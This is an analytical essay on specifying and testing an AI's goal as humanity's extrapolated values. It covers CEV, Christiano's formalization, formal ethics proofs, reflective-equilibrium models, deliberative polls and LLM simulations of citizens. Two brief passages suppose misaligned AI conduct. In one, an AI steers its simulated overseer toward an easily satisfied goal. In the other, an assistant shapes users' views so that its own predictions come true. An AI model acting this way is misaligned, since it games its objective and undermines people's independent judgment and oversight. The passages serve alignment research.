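In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposed a goal for a future superintelligent AI that fits the first reading. His first example is a man called Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is A, but Yudkowsky says Fred's volition is B, because he would choose B if he knew where the diamond was.

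Yudkowsky extends this to everyone. The AI should act on "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", were closer to the people we would like to be, and "had grown up farther together". It should do so only where these imagined futures converge and people's wishes support each other. Yudkowsky expects the procedure to find any moral argument that would convince every open-minded person. But the procedure would miss a moral truth that people would never come to accept.

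None of these conditions is exact. In Yudkowsky's account, the AI takes what it knows about Fred's brain, does "something complicated", and produces Fred's volition. He thought nobody could write the complicated part as an ordinary program, and that programmers would have to teach it to a generally intelligent AI.

Yudkowsky names three quantities, which he calls ad hoc. Spread is how unpredictable a person's volition is. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when someone would refuse a banana if they got one and complain if they didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. He suggests that a strong, clear preference of 10 percent of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one of 60 percent, but gives no formula for this.

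Yudkowsky's description fits at least two formulas, and the choice between them could decide the outcome. Suppose the 60 percent have a preference of strength 2 and the 10 percent have an opposing preference of strength 9. If we multiply each share by the strength, the majority wins by 120 to 90. If we square the strength first, the minority wins by 810 to 240.

Yudkowsky wanted the AI to begin by working out which procedure people would want, and then replace the programmers' version with that one. This would make mistakes in the first version less harmful, but programmers would still have to choose a starting point. Yudkowsky admits that different starting points might lead to different final procedures, each the best by its own standard, and he doesn't mind as long as people end up somewhere nice. This makes agreement between teams hard to use as a check, since two teams could both do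 everything right and get different verdicts.

Yudkowsky also considered a "Last Judge", a person who would look at the predicted outcome and approve or reject it. He was wary of the idea because someone from 1800 who saw the America of 2000 would be horrified by some of the improvements.

### Christiano's formal definition

The computer scientist Paul Christiano tried to specify such a goal precisely in *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012). "Indirect normativity" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for giving an AI a way to find out what to value, rather than a list of values.

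Christiano proposes defining a particular person mathematically, as the simplest program that reproduces detailed measurements of their brain. The definition places this simulated person in a virtual environment with an almost unlimited computer, where they can think for as long as they like and simulate other people to consult. The AI's goal is whatever the person finally decides on.

Nobody could run this simulation, so the AI would have to reason about its result. People do the same in arithmetic. The number 7 to the power 10¹⁰⁰ has far too many digits to write down, but its last digit must be 1, because 7⁴ = 2,401 ends in 1 and 10¹⁰⁰ is a multiple of 4.

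"The simplest program" has an exact meaning, but no general method can find that program. To be sure that no shorter program would work, we would need to know what every shorter one produces, including those that may never stop. The simplest program that fits the measurements may also be wrong. Suppose we know only that someone said 1, 2 and 4. A program that doubles each number fits and predicts 8, but a program that adds 1, then 2, then 3 also fits and predicts 7. Far more detailed measurements would rule out most wrong programs, but the definition doesn't guarantee that they would rule out every program that differs from the person in some important way.

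The definition contains hardly any ethics. The simulated person decides what to think about, whom to consult and when to stop. This is largely how Christiano avoids Yudkowsky's vagueness, but it makes the result depend entirely on what one person does in very strange conditions.

A comment in a discussion of *Formalizing value extrapolation* describes another danger. The simulated person might try to predict how the AI will behave and take that prediction into account. The AI could then choose its behavior so that the person settles on a goal that is easy to achieve. The AI would then satisfy the definition, but the result might have little to do with anyone's values.

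Christiano says his proposal was, to his knowledge, the first precise goal to meet a "not terrible" bar. By this he means that pursuing it without restrictions would not obviously lead to terrible consequences, but he doesn't consider it an adequate solution.

A later proposal specifies the reflection in more detail. *New metaethical AI summary and Q and A at UC Berkeley* defines a brain's "rational utility function" as the one its decision algorithm would arrive at with better decisions and no "unrelated distortions of value". When a reader asked how anyone could measure such distortions, the reply was that better decisions are those that best satisfy the brain's higher-order preferences about what to value and how to decide. This is more definite, but it assumes a theory of which changes in a person's values are legitimate. A commenter on *25 min talk on metaethical AI with questions from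 Stuart* prefers Christiano's design in one respect, because it assumes less about what morality is.

### Whether full information gives one answer

All these proposals assume there is a fact about what a person would want under better conditions. Some philosophers had already proposed a similar idea, defining a person's good as what that person would want for themselves if fully informed. David Sobel and Connie Rosati published influential objections to this definition in 1994 and 1995.

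Sobel argued that people can learn some things only by living a certain life. To compare farming with playing in a city orchestra, the informed person would have to know what each life is like from the inside. If they live one life after the other, the order can change the result. Suppose someone rates the farm at 7 if it comes first but at 4 after the excitement of the city, and rates the orchestra at 6 either way. They would rate the farm higher, 7 to 6, if they farmed first, but the orchestra higher, 6 to 4, if they played in the orchestra first.

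We could imagine the person forgetting each life before starting the next, then remembering them all at the end. But someone who remembers the orchestra may be unable to recapture the contentment of a farmer who never thought of leaving.

Rosati objects that the informed person may be too different from the original one. Anyone who could vividly imagine every possible life would need a different memory, imagination and perhaps temperament. There are many ways to make these changes, and they could lead to different advice. It is also unclear why the original person should accept the judgment of someone so unlike them.

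*Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* illustrates how large the difference could be by contrasting a hunter-gatherer who wants to become chief with a modern computer scientist who wants to know whether a pattern in a mathematical grid game will die out. Yudkowsky's Fred is also a hunter-gatherer, and Yudkowsky accepts that different possible futures of Fred would probably write different AIs.

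The philosopher Peter Railton had already proposed a version of the theory that answers part of this. He asks what the informed version of a person would want the original person to want, given the original person's actual situation. The informed version of a farmer may find farming dull and still see that it suits the farmer. But the answer may depend on which informed version we ask.

We could also ask for less information. The resident who opposes the clinic because of traffic needs the traffic counts, not knowledge of what every possible life is like. If each change to her view is small enough for her to accept when someone explains it, the result is still recognizably her own view. This seems right for the clinic, but over hundreds of small changes, the same person could end up with very different views.

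The most promising reply is to try many orders of learning and report only the conclusions they share. Ten topics can be learned in 3,628,800 orders, so a program would probably have to sample them. Yudkowsky similarly wants the AI to leave options open where a person's volition is unpredictable. But the specification must then allow "no answer" as a verdict, and this may be common on the questions where people most want help.

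### Gewirth's argument in Isabelle

Proof checking has a more definite task when the argument to be checked is a moral one. In 1978 the philosopher Alan Gewirth argued that anyone who acts for a purpose must accept that all such agents have a right to freedom and well-being, or else contradict themselves. In *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019) formalized this argument in Isabelle, the proof assistant that Bauer and Nipkow had used for Flyspeck's tame graphs.

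Fuenmayor and Benzmüller first had to define "ought" and "possible" in Isabelle, and they based their definitions on an existing logic of obligation. They also needed a kind of truth that depends on who is speaking. For example, "I am here" is true whenever someone says it, even though that person could have been somewhere else. They use this kind of truth to represent Gewirth's claim that his conclusion is necessary from every agent's own point of view.

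The argument runs roughly as follows. I act for some purpose, so I regard that purpose as good. I need freedom and well-being to act for any purpose, so I must regard them as good too. I therefore ought to have them, and others ought not to interfere with them, which is what it means to have a right to them. Nothing in the argument depends on who I am, so every agent has this right.

The original argument had gaps, and Isabelle accepted the proof only with extra premises. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2026), in *Formalisation and Evaluation of Alan Gewirth's Proof*, explain the origin of each premise in the current version of their code. The fourth row of the table combines two axioms, so there are nine in total, not counting those of the underlying logic.

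| Premise | Origin |
|---|---|
| If someone acts for a purpose, it is good for them | Gewirth |
| If a purpose is good for someone, so is whatever they need for it | Gewirth |
| Everyone needs freedom and well-being for every purpose | Gewirth |
| People can have freedom and well-being, and can lack them | Needed because the logic allows no duty to do what is impossible or unavoidable |
| Being an agent is an essential property of whoever has it | Added |
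| If something is possible, and good for someone as a matter of definition, it ought to be so | Added |
| If something ought to be so, it ought to be possible | Added, but close to Gewirth's own words |
| Something is impossible exactly when somebody interferes with it | Added |

The sixth premise contains the step that many of Gewirth's critics reject. In the formal language, "good" always refers to a person, as in "good for Anna", but "ought" doesn't. The premise moves from what is good for Anna to what ought to be so, without reference to any person. A critic can say that Anna's needs give her a reason to act but don't create duties for anyone else. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller call this premise the weakest they could find that makes the proof work. A critic can accept that the conclusion follows from the premises but reject it by rejecting this premise.

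The last premise is odd if we read it literally. If a rockfall traps a hiker alone in the mountains, so that freedom is impossible for now, the premise implies that somebody is interfering. The proof uses the premise to get from "this ought to be possible" to "nobody ought to interfere". Fuenmayor and Benzmüller tried a weaker version, but their tools could neither complete the proof with it nor find a counterexample.

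They also checked that the premises don't contradict each other, using a program called Nitpick to search for a small imaginary case in which all of them hold. It found one with a single person and two possible worlds. This case proves that the premises are consistent, and anyone can check it without trusting Nitpick. But consistent premises can still be false, such as "Everyone who owns a bicycle ought to own two." Because the case has only one person, it also can't show how the rights of two people would fit together.

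A standard laptop verifies the whole proof in under a second. This shows that the conclusion follows in this logic, but other logics are possible. *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (2019), which presents the wider framework behind this work, leaves versions based on logics of agency for future research.

### A formal model of reflective equilibrium

Gewirth's argument starts from fixed premises, but people who reflect may revise theirs. One method for doing this is reflective equilibrium. Someone starts with judgments about a topic, looks for principles that account for them, and then drops judgments or changes principles until the two agree. John Rawls, who named the method, thought the resulting principles represent a person's moral conception, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*. His view is closer to the first reading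 of a computed value.

Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, turned the method into a program. Its inputs are a list of sentences, the logical connections between them, a person's starting judgments and three weights. Their main example has seven sentences, which we can call P, Q, a, b, c, d and e. P implies a, b, c and not d. Q implies c, d, e and not b, so P and Q can't both be true. The program gives each combination of judgments and principles a score,

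Z = 0.35A + 0.55S + 0.1F,

where A measures how well the principles account for the judgments, S how systematic the principles are, and F how faithful the judgments are to the starting ones. Each can be at most 1.

Suppose someone starts out believing Q, a, b and c, which are inconsistent together. If they adopt P as their only principle and accept exactly what it implies, they have to give up only Q. A and S are then 1, and F is 1 − (1/7)² ≈ 0.980, because they gave up one judgment and there are seven sentences. If they adopt Q instead, they have to give up a and b, and F falls to 1 − (2/7)² ≈ 0.918. The total scores are 0.998 for P and 0.992 for Q, so the person should switch to P, although they started out believing Q.

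Suppose someone starts with the judgments a, b, c, d and e and has no view on P or Q. If they adopt P, they lose d and e, and if they adopt Q, they lose a and b. Both choices score 0.992, and nothing else scores higher. The program ends up with one or the other depending on its random choices. Sobel and Rosati worried that idealized reflection might have no unique result, and that happens here even though every part of the specification is exact.

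An exact formula can also differ from what its designers meant. Beisbart and colleagues say a theory is more systematic if it has more consequences. But their formula gives every theory with one principle the maximum S of 1, even if that principle implies only itself. A formal proof that the program computes this formula correctly would not reveal the mismatch.

The program finds the best principles for the current judgments, then the best judgments for those principles. It repeats these steps until nothing changes, rather than comparing all combinations at once. Beisbart and colleagues gave an ordinary mathematical proof that the process always stops and that the score never falls. The process reached the highest possible score in 95 percent of 500 simulations with random starting judgments and in 88 percent of another 500 with random weights.

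The other runs gave wrong answers if the computed value is specified as the result with the highest score, but they were right by definition if it is specified as whatever the process leads to. Beisbart and colleagues note that philosophers have paid too little attention to how the process relates to its target.

Later simulations searched for full equilibria, using 13,000 random sets of logical connections with two random starting points for each. A full equilibrium has the highest possible score, and its principles imply exactly the person's judgments. Of the starting points that led to a full equilibrium, 77 percent led to only one. But when each starting point in a pair led to only one, it was the same one in just 27 percent of pairs. Reflection still brought views closer together, raising the share of pairs whose views could all be true together from 7 percent to 31 percent.

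The simulated people in these tests don't talk to each other. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, modeled a community and found that it rarely settles on a small number of equilibria, even though each member reaches one. Real disagreements in a town or across the planet involve far more than seven sentences, so a program that must return one verdict for everybody would probably need a further rule for combining different results.

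The letters in these simulations don't stand for anything in particular. If P were a monstrous principle and a, b and c were judgments in its favor, the scores would be the same.

### What a proof checker could certify

Proof checking helps most with execution, one of the four links between a question and an answer. Isabelle has shown that Gewirth's conclusion follows from the nine premises and the logic. In the equilibrium model, a verified program could confirm the highest score by trying every case, if there aren't too many. A person can accept each sentence, reject it or have no view, so seven sentences allow 3⁷ − 1 = 2,186 non-empty sets of judgments. One reconstruction of a famous article on moral dilemmas has 25 sentences, which allow about 850 billion. With a hundred sentences, there would be far too many cases to try, and someone would have to find a proof that doesn't check each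 one.

Checking a proof can't give people a reason to accept its premises. A valid proof guarantees only that the conclusion is at least as likely as all the premises together. Someone who is 90 percent sure of each of the nine premises, and thinks their truth is independent, should be only 0.9⁹ ≈ 39 percent sure that all nine are true. They may have reasons outside the proof to believe the conclusion. The premises of the Riemann proof, by contrast, are Lean's three standard axioms, which mathematicians had already accepted for other purposes.

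The first and last links can fail too. Gewirth's conclusion is about what agents must accept to avoid a contradiction, not what they would accept after reflection. Someone who reflected on the proof might give up a premise instead of accepting the conclusion. A person who hears that a computer has verified a universal right to freedom may think the computer has established a moral truth, when Isabelle has checked only that some premises imply the right.

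Unlike the Riemann hypothesis, a computed value has no statement that experts agreed on beforehand. The premises may not be fixed beforehand either. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller knew the conclusion they wanted and added premises until the proof went through. This is a good way to find out what an argument depends on, but the success of the proof is then no evidence for the added premises. Beisbart and colleagues similarly suggest that researchers could choose the weights that give the most plausible results, much as climate modelers tune a parameter. To avoid this problem, people would have to agree on the premises, the weights and the stopping rule before they knew the verdict.

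## Testing a computed value against people's actual reflection

Even if people agreed on the premises, the weights and the stopping rule before they saw a verdict, they would still want to compare the system with something they can observe, as climate scientists compare models with thermometer readings. Nobody can observe idealized reflection, but people do reflect in ordinary ways, such as when they spend a weekend discussing a policy, answer a survey differently the second time, or live in a society that changes its mind over centuries. A system that computes where reflection leads should be able to predict some of these outcomes.

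### What a weekend of deliberation changes

Some of the best data come from deliberative polls, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed. Organizers survey a random sample of the public, bring them together to study and discuss the questions, and then survey them again. They want to know what the public would think if it had time to consider an issue properly, which is a modest version of asking what people would think after idealized reflection.

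In September 2019, 526 registered voters met in Dallas for a long weekend as part of a poll called America in One Room. They read the strongest arguments for and against 47 policy proposals, talked in moderated groups of about 13, and questioned panels of experts who disagreed with each other. They privately rated each proposal from 0 to 10 before and after the weekend. A control group of 844 people answered the same questions at home, and their views hardly changed.

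*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) reports that some of the participants' views changed a lot. Republican support for admitting fewer refugees fell from 65 to 34 percent, and Republican support for protecting people whose parents had brought them into the country illegally as children rose from 36 to 61 percent. Views on a plan for large investments in infrastructure and renewable energy barely changed in either party. Questions like the one about refugees are better tests, because a system that always predicts no change would be wrong by 31 points.

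Averages can hide large changes in individual answers. If half of a group goes from 3 to 7 and the other half from 7 to 3, everyone has changed their mind, but the average is still 5. *Beyond Polarization* (2026), which analyzes three large deliberative polls, found a similar pattern, with participants changing their positions relative to one another rather than simply shifting together. A good test would therefore compare predictions with individual answers as well as averages.

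It is also unclear which answers the system should predict. In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (2024), Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues combined each participant's answers on the 26 most polarized proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative).

| | Before | After the weekend | Ten months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 26 proposals | 4.14 | 3.87 | 4.05 |
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 |
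| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 |

Two-thirds of the overall change had disappeared by the following July, and the rest seems to disappear when participants are compared with the control group. Fishkin and colleagues think this matters little for consulting the public, since the organizers want people's judgment while the arguments are fresh, but it matters a good deal for a computed value. Idealized reflection presumably excludes forgetting, which is a reason to prefer the scores from the end of the weekend. But some participants may have heard a good argument during those ten months, and their later scores would then be closer to what they would endorse.

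### Language models as participants

Two studies from September 2026 tested whether language models can stand in for participants in such polls. The models did badly, though one of the tests was not quite fair.

*Before You Poll with LLMs* (Wali and Tayyab, 2026) gave five models the demographic profiles of people who had attended America in One Room. Each simulated participant answered the questions, read a balanced briefing and answered again. The table shows how hostility toward the opposing party changed on the 0-to-10 scale.

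| Participants | Change in hostility |
|---|---|
| Real people | −0.21 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.50 |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −1.04 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.36 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.42 |

Wali and Tayyab acknowledge that the simulated people had only the briefing, without the weekend of discussion that the real people had. Fishkin and colleagues note that in earlier polls, people who received only information changed their opinions little or not at all. Judged against those polls, the DeepSeek result, which the study counts as a failure, may be the most realistic of the five.

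In another part of the experiment, the researchers replaced the briefing with encyclopedia articles on subjects such as pasta and chess, and the participants simulated by GPT-5.1 and Gemini each became less hostile by 0.75 points. This result is harder to excuse because such articles give nobody a reason to think better of the other party, so something else must have changed the models' answers.

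Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, used newer models and a 2017 South Korean poll on whether to finish two nuclear reactors. They built simulated participants from the records of 498 real respondents, gave them summaries of both sides' arguments and had them debate in groups of six. Among the real participants who took a side, support for finishing the reactors rose from 57.0 to 59.2 percent. Across six models, simulated support started between 29 and 89 percent and ended between 31 and 49 percent. A prediction that real support would not change from the first survey would have been off by only about two points.

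The debates made little difference. When the simulated participants couldn't see what the others had said, their final support was within nine points of what it was after a debate, and it was still wrong. Their positions seem to have shifted because of the text the models generated for each participant, rather than because of the other participants' arguments.

### From a weekend to a century

A system built for this purpose might do much better. In an invented example, such a system predicts that 62 percent of people will support a proposal after a weekend of deliberation. Organizers then hold the poll with 526 participants and find that 58 percent support it.

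A sample of that size has a margin of error of about 4.2 points, so the miss could be due to chance. How good the prediction was depends on where opinion started. If support was 45 percent before the weekend, predicting no change would have missed by 13 points, while the system missed by only 4. On the kind of scale Hausfather and colleagues used for old climate projections, that is a skill of 1 − 4/13 ≈ 0.69. But if support started at 57 percent, predicting no change would have missed by only 1 point, so the system did worse.

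Suppose support did start at 45 percent, and the system then does equally well on fifty more polls. People would have good reason to consider it adequate for predicting the results of a weekend of reflection, at least for similar questions and a similar public, but they would have learned very little about whether it can predict the results of a century of reflection.

Participants in America in One Room discussed five topics over a weekend, each in two 90-minute sessions, for a total of about 15 hours. Someone who reflected for 1,500 hours a year for a hundred years would spend 150,000 hours, the equivalent of 10,000 such weekends. In one hypothetical version of the system, version A, people's views settle during the first weekend and then do not change. In version B, further thought reduces support for the proposal by 0.004 percentage points per weekend.

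| Amount of reflection | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 weekend | 62.0% | 62.0% |
| 100 weekends | 62.0% | 61.6% |
| 10,000 weekends | 62% | 22% |

The two versions produce opposite answers after a century, but no real poll could distinguish them after a weekend, because reducing the margin of error to 0.004 points would take more than half a billion participants.

Climate scientists face a milder form of this problem when they use models tested under mild warming to project strong warming. The two climate models in the earlier example diverged when the forcing tripled, but here the increase is ten-thousandfold. And no one knows of a law, like the conservation of energy, that limits how far a person's values can move.

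### Simulating one person at a time

Researchers can also compare a simulated person's answers with the real person's, question by question. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024, since revised), Park, Zou and colleagues had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. They gave a language model each person's interview and survey answers and asked it to predict that person's answers to other questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. The participants took the survey again two weeks later.

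| Prediction | Matches the person's first answers |
|---|---|
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Simulation from demographic facts alone | 60.4% |
| Simulation from the interview and survey | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Researchers often divide the simulation's accuracy by the person's own consistency, which here gives 92 percent. This overstates the simulation's success, because giving everyone the most common answer would score 75 percent on the same measure. The simulation closes about two-thirds of the gap between that baseline and the person's own consistency, which is still a real achievement.

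Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) got worse results from a tougher test. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, they built simulations of people from their answers to more than 500 questions, then ran 19 new studies on the same people, measuring 164 outcomes. The average correlation between the simulated and real answers was 0.20, which accounts for only 4 percent of the variation between people. Simulations that used only demographic facts reached about 0.15. Using new studies also reduced the risk that the model had already seen the results, which Peng and colleagues regard as a weakness of earlier tests based on well-known surveys and experiments.

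Park and colleagues have answered part of this criticism. In the revised study, the richer simulations agreed more often with the actual person than with a demographic stereotype. The two groups used different models and questions, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement would carry over to new kinds of questions.

Neither study tests reflection, because nobody asked the participants to think anything over. About a fifth of the answers changed within two weeks anyway. Some people probably misread a question, and others may have reconsidered it. A system that computes values would have to treat a misreading differently from a reconsidered answer, but the two look the same in the data.

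In games with real money, the simulated people chose the most profitable option more often than the real ones did, and the interviews didn't correct this. The difference was a failure of the simulation, because someone who shares money with a stranger may well stand by that choice after any amount of thought. A supporter of computed values therefore can't assume that the simulation shows the person after idealized reflection, with the errors removed.

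Training a model to be a helpful assistant may make it worse at simulating people. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes a benchmark on which such training made models behave less like people. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) sensibly treats simulated answers as predictions rather than observations. If ten thousand simulated people endorse a verdict, their answers should not be counted as ten thousand pieces of evidence for it.

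### Nine centuries of moral change

Climate scientists can test their models on past climates that were very different from today's. The nearest equivalent for values is history. In *ProgressGym* (2024), Qiu, Zhang and colleagues collected 38 gigabytes of text from the thirteenth to the twenty-first century and trained 18 language models, two on each century's texts. Each model stands in for the people of its century. The group measured the models' values with 5,104 questions about moral dilemmas and views of the world, and condensed the answers into 19 numbers.

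They then set an AI system three tasks:

- **Follow:** keep up with the values of each century as it arrives.
- **Predict:** come close to the values of later centuries using only the evidence so far.
- **Coevolve:** influence the simulated people while learning from them, without holding back their progress.

The second task is the closest to the test a computed value needs, since it involves predicting where a society's values will go. Unfortunately, it compares a model with other models, and nobody can ask people from the thirteenth century whether the model standing in for them is accurate. The texts are almost all in English and come from the minority of people who could write and whose work was preserved.

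There is also very little history to test on. Nine centuries contain only eight changes from one century to the next. Even if those changes were independent, a method that predicted all eight correctly could still have an error rate of 30 percent, because a method with that error rate has about a 6 percent chance (0.7⁸) of getting all eight right.

A more basic objection is that moral change may not be progress. The scoring rewards closeness to later values, whether or not they were better. The transatlantic slave trade grew enormously between the sixteenth and eighteenth centuries, so a system could have earned credit for predicting growing acceptance of it. In the texts that Qiu and colleagues collected, religious content peaks in the sixteenth century and drops sharply after the seventeenth, and readers will disagree about whether that was an improvement.

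One reply is that a computed value may only be a claim about what people would endorse, so later values don't have to be better as long as reflection produced them. That reply depends on reflection being the main cause of moral change, but wars, epidemics and new machines also changed what people valued, and the texts don't show which cause was at work. Restricting the test to changes that almost everyone now approves of, such as the abolition of slavery, would let the system pass just by matching our current views. It would be fairer to have historians pick episodes in which people on both sides heard the arguments and some changed their minds, in either direction. There may not be many well-documented cases.

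### When the system has seen the answers or shaped them

The historical test has another flaw, which many tests of language models share. Qiu and colleagues started from Llama 3, which had already learned from modern text, and trained it further on the older texts, so even the model for the thirteenth century contains traces of later beliefs. Researchers could train a model from scratch on texts from before a chosen year, but they would have far less text than today's models learn from.

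The results of America in One Room were published in 2021, so a model's training data may include those too. Jang and colleagues checked for this in the South Korean case. All six of their models had learned that the real panel recommended finishing the reactors. When the researchers repeated the experiment with a fictional name for the plant, no model came more than two points closer to the real result, and three moved further away. So what the models had learned about the outcome doesn't explain why they missed it.

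A system that did well on an old poll could be suspected of already knowing the results, and changing a name might not disguise a famous case. The remedy is to publish the prediction, or at least lodge it with someone, before the predicted event takes place. Hansen's forecast after the Pinatubo eruption was so convincing because he published it in advance.

A harder problem arises if the system being tested has partly shaped people's views. Suppose the residents of the town with the planned clinic have been asking an AI assistant about it for a year. Half of them would have supported the clinic anyway, and the assistant has persuaded another 12 percent. If the same system now predicts 62 percent support, it will be right, but this won't be evidence that it can predict what residents would conclude through their own reflection.

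Over a weekend, organizers can deal with this by keeping the prediction secret and including a control group that doesn't use the assistant. Neither precaution helps much in a society where nearly everyone has relied on such systems for decades. The Coevolve task examines that situation, though only with simulated people. *DeliberationBench* (2026) proposes deliberative polls as a standard for judging how AI systems influence their users' views, which is reasonable because many people consider deliberation a fair way to change minds. But if developers trained assistants to meet this standard, users would arrive at the next poll already holding the views the weekend was supposed to produce, and the poll would no longer be an independent test.

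### A record on easier questions

Developers could also build a record of the system's accuracy on questions that people can settle quickly. For example, a system could predict that the resident who opposes the clinic will drop her objection when she sees the traffic counts. Someone then shows her the counts and asks whether she still objects. Thousands of such predictions would take little effort to check.

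Yudkowsky would call this a short-distance case, in which people readily agree once someone explains the conclusion. At medium distance, they would need extended education and argument before the conclusion seemed obvious. At long distance, people as they are now would find it incomprehensible. Researchers can test short-distance predictions in an afternoon and some medium-distance ones by following students through a course, but they have no way to test long-distance ones.

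A record like this is most informative when the misses grow with longer reflection. If the average miss grows from 2 points after an hour to 15 after a year, people know not to rely on the system to predict the result of a century of reflection. If it stays at 2 points, they still can't rule out version B from the invented example, because a year of reflection would have shifted its prediction by only 0.4 points.

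### The Last Judge

The remaining check is the Last Judge, who looks at the output before it takes effect and can only approve or reject it. Such a judge may reject real improvements. Yudkowsky thinks that even most abolitionists of 1800 would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and might have wondered whether ending slavery was a good idea if it led to that.

Suppose a system produces 100 verdicts, of which 80 are sound and 20 are faulty, and that 20 of the sound verdicts and 15 of the faulty ones would shock people today. A judge who rejects every shocking verdict approves 65, of which only 5 are faulty. About 8 percent of the approved verdicts are therefore faulty, compared with 20 percent of the original 100. But the judge also rejects 20 sound verdicts, probably including the ones people had most to learn from.

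Rejecting some good ideas seems acceptable when accepting a bad one would be irreversible, because people can usually come back to a good idea later. Yudkowsky wants the system itself to follow a similar rule and require much less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about.

The protection weakens if developers keep trying. Suppose a judge wrongly approves only 5 percent of faulty outputs. If the developers respond to each rejection by adjusting the system and submitting another faulty output, the judge has a 64 percent chance of approving one of the first twenty. The developers also can't learn what was wrong from a single approve-or-reject verdict, so they may fix whatever the judge noticed and leave the fault in place.

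A judge who could ask for reasons would do better. In the clinic case, the judge could check the traffic counts and talk to a few residents. But if a verdict rests on a century of imagined thought, the explanation might take years to follow, and the judge would have to rely on a summary written by the system under test.
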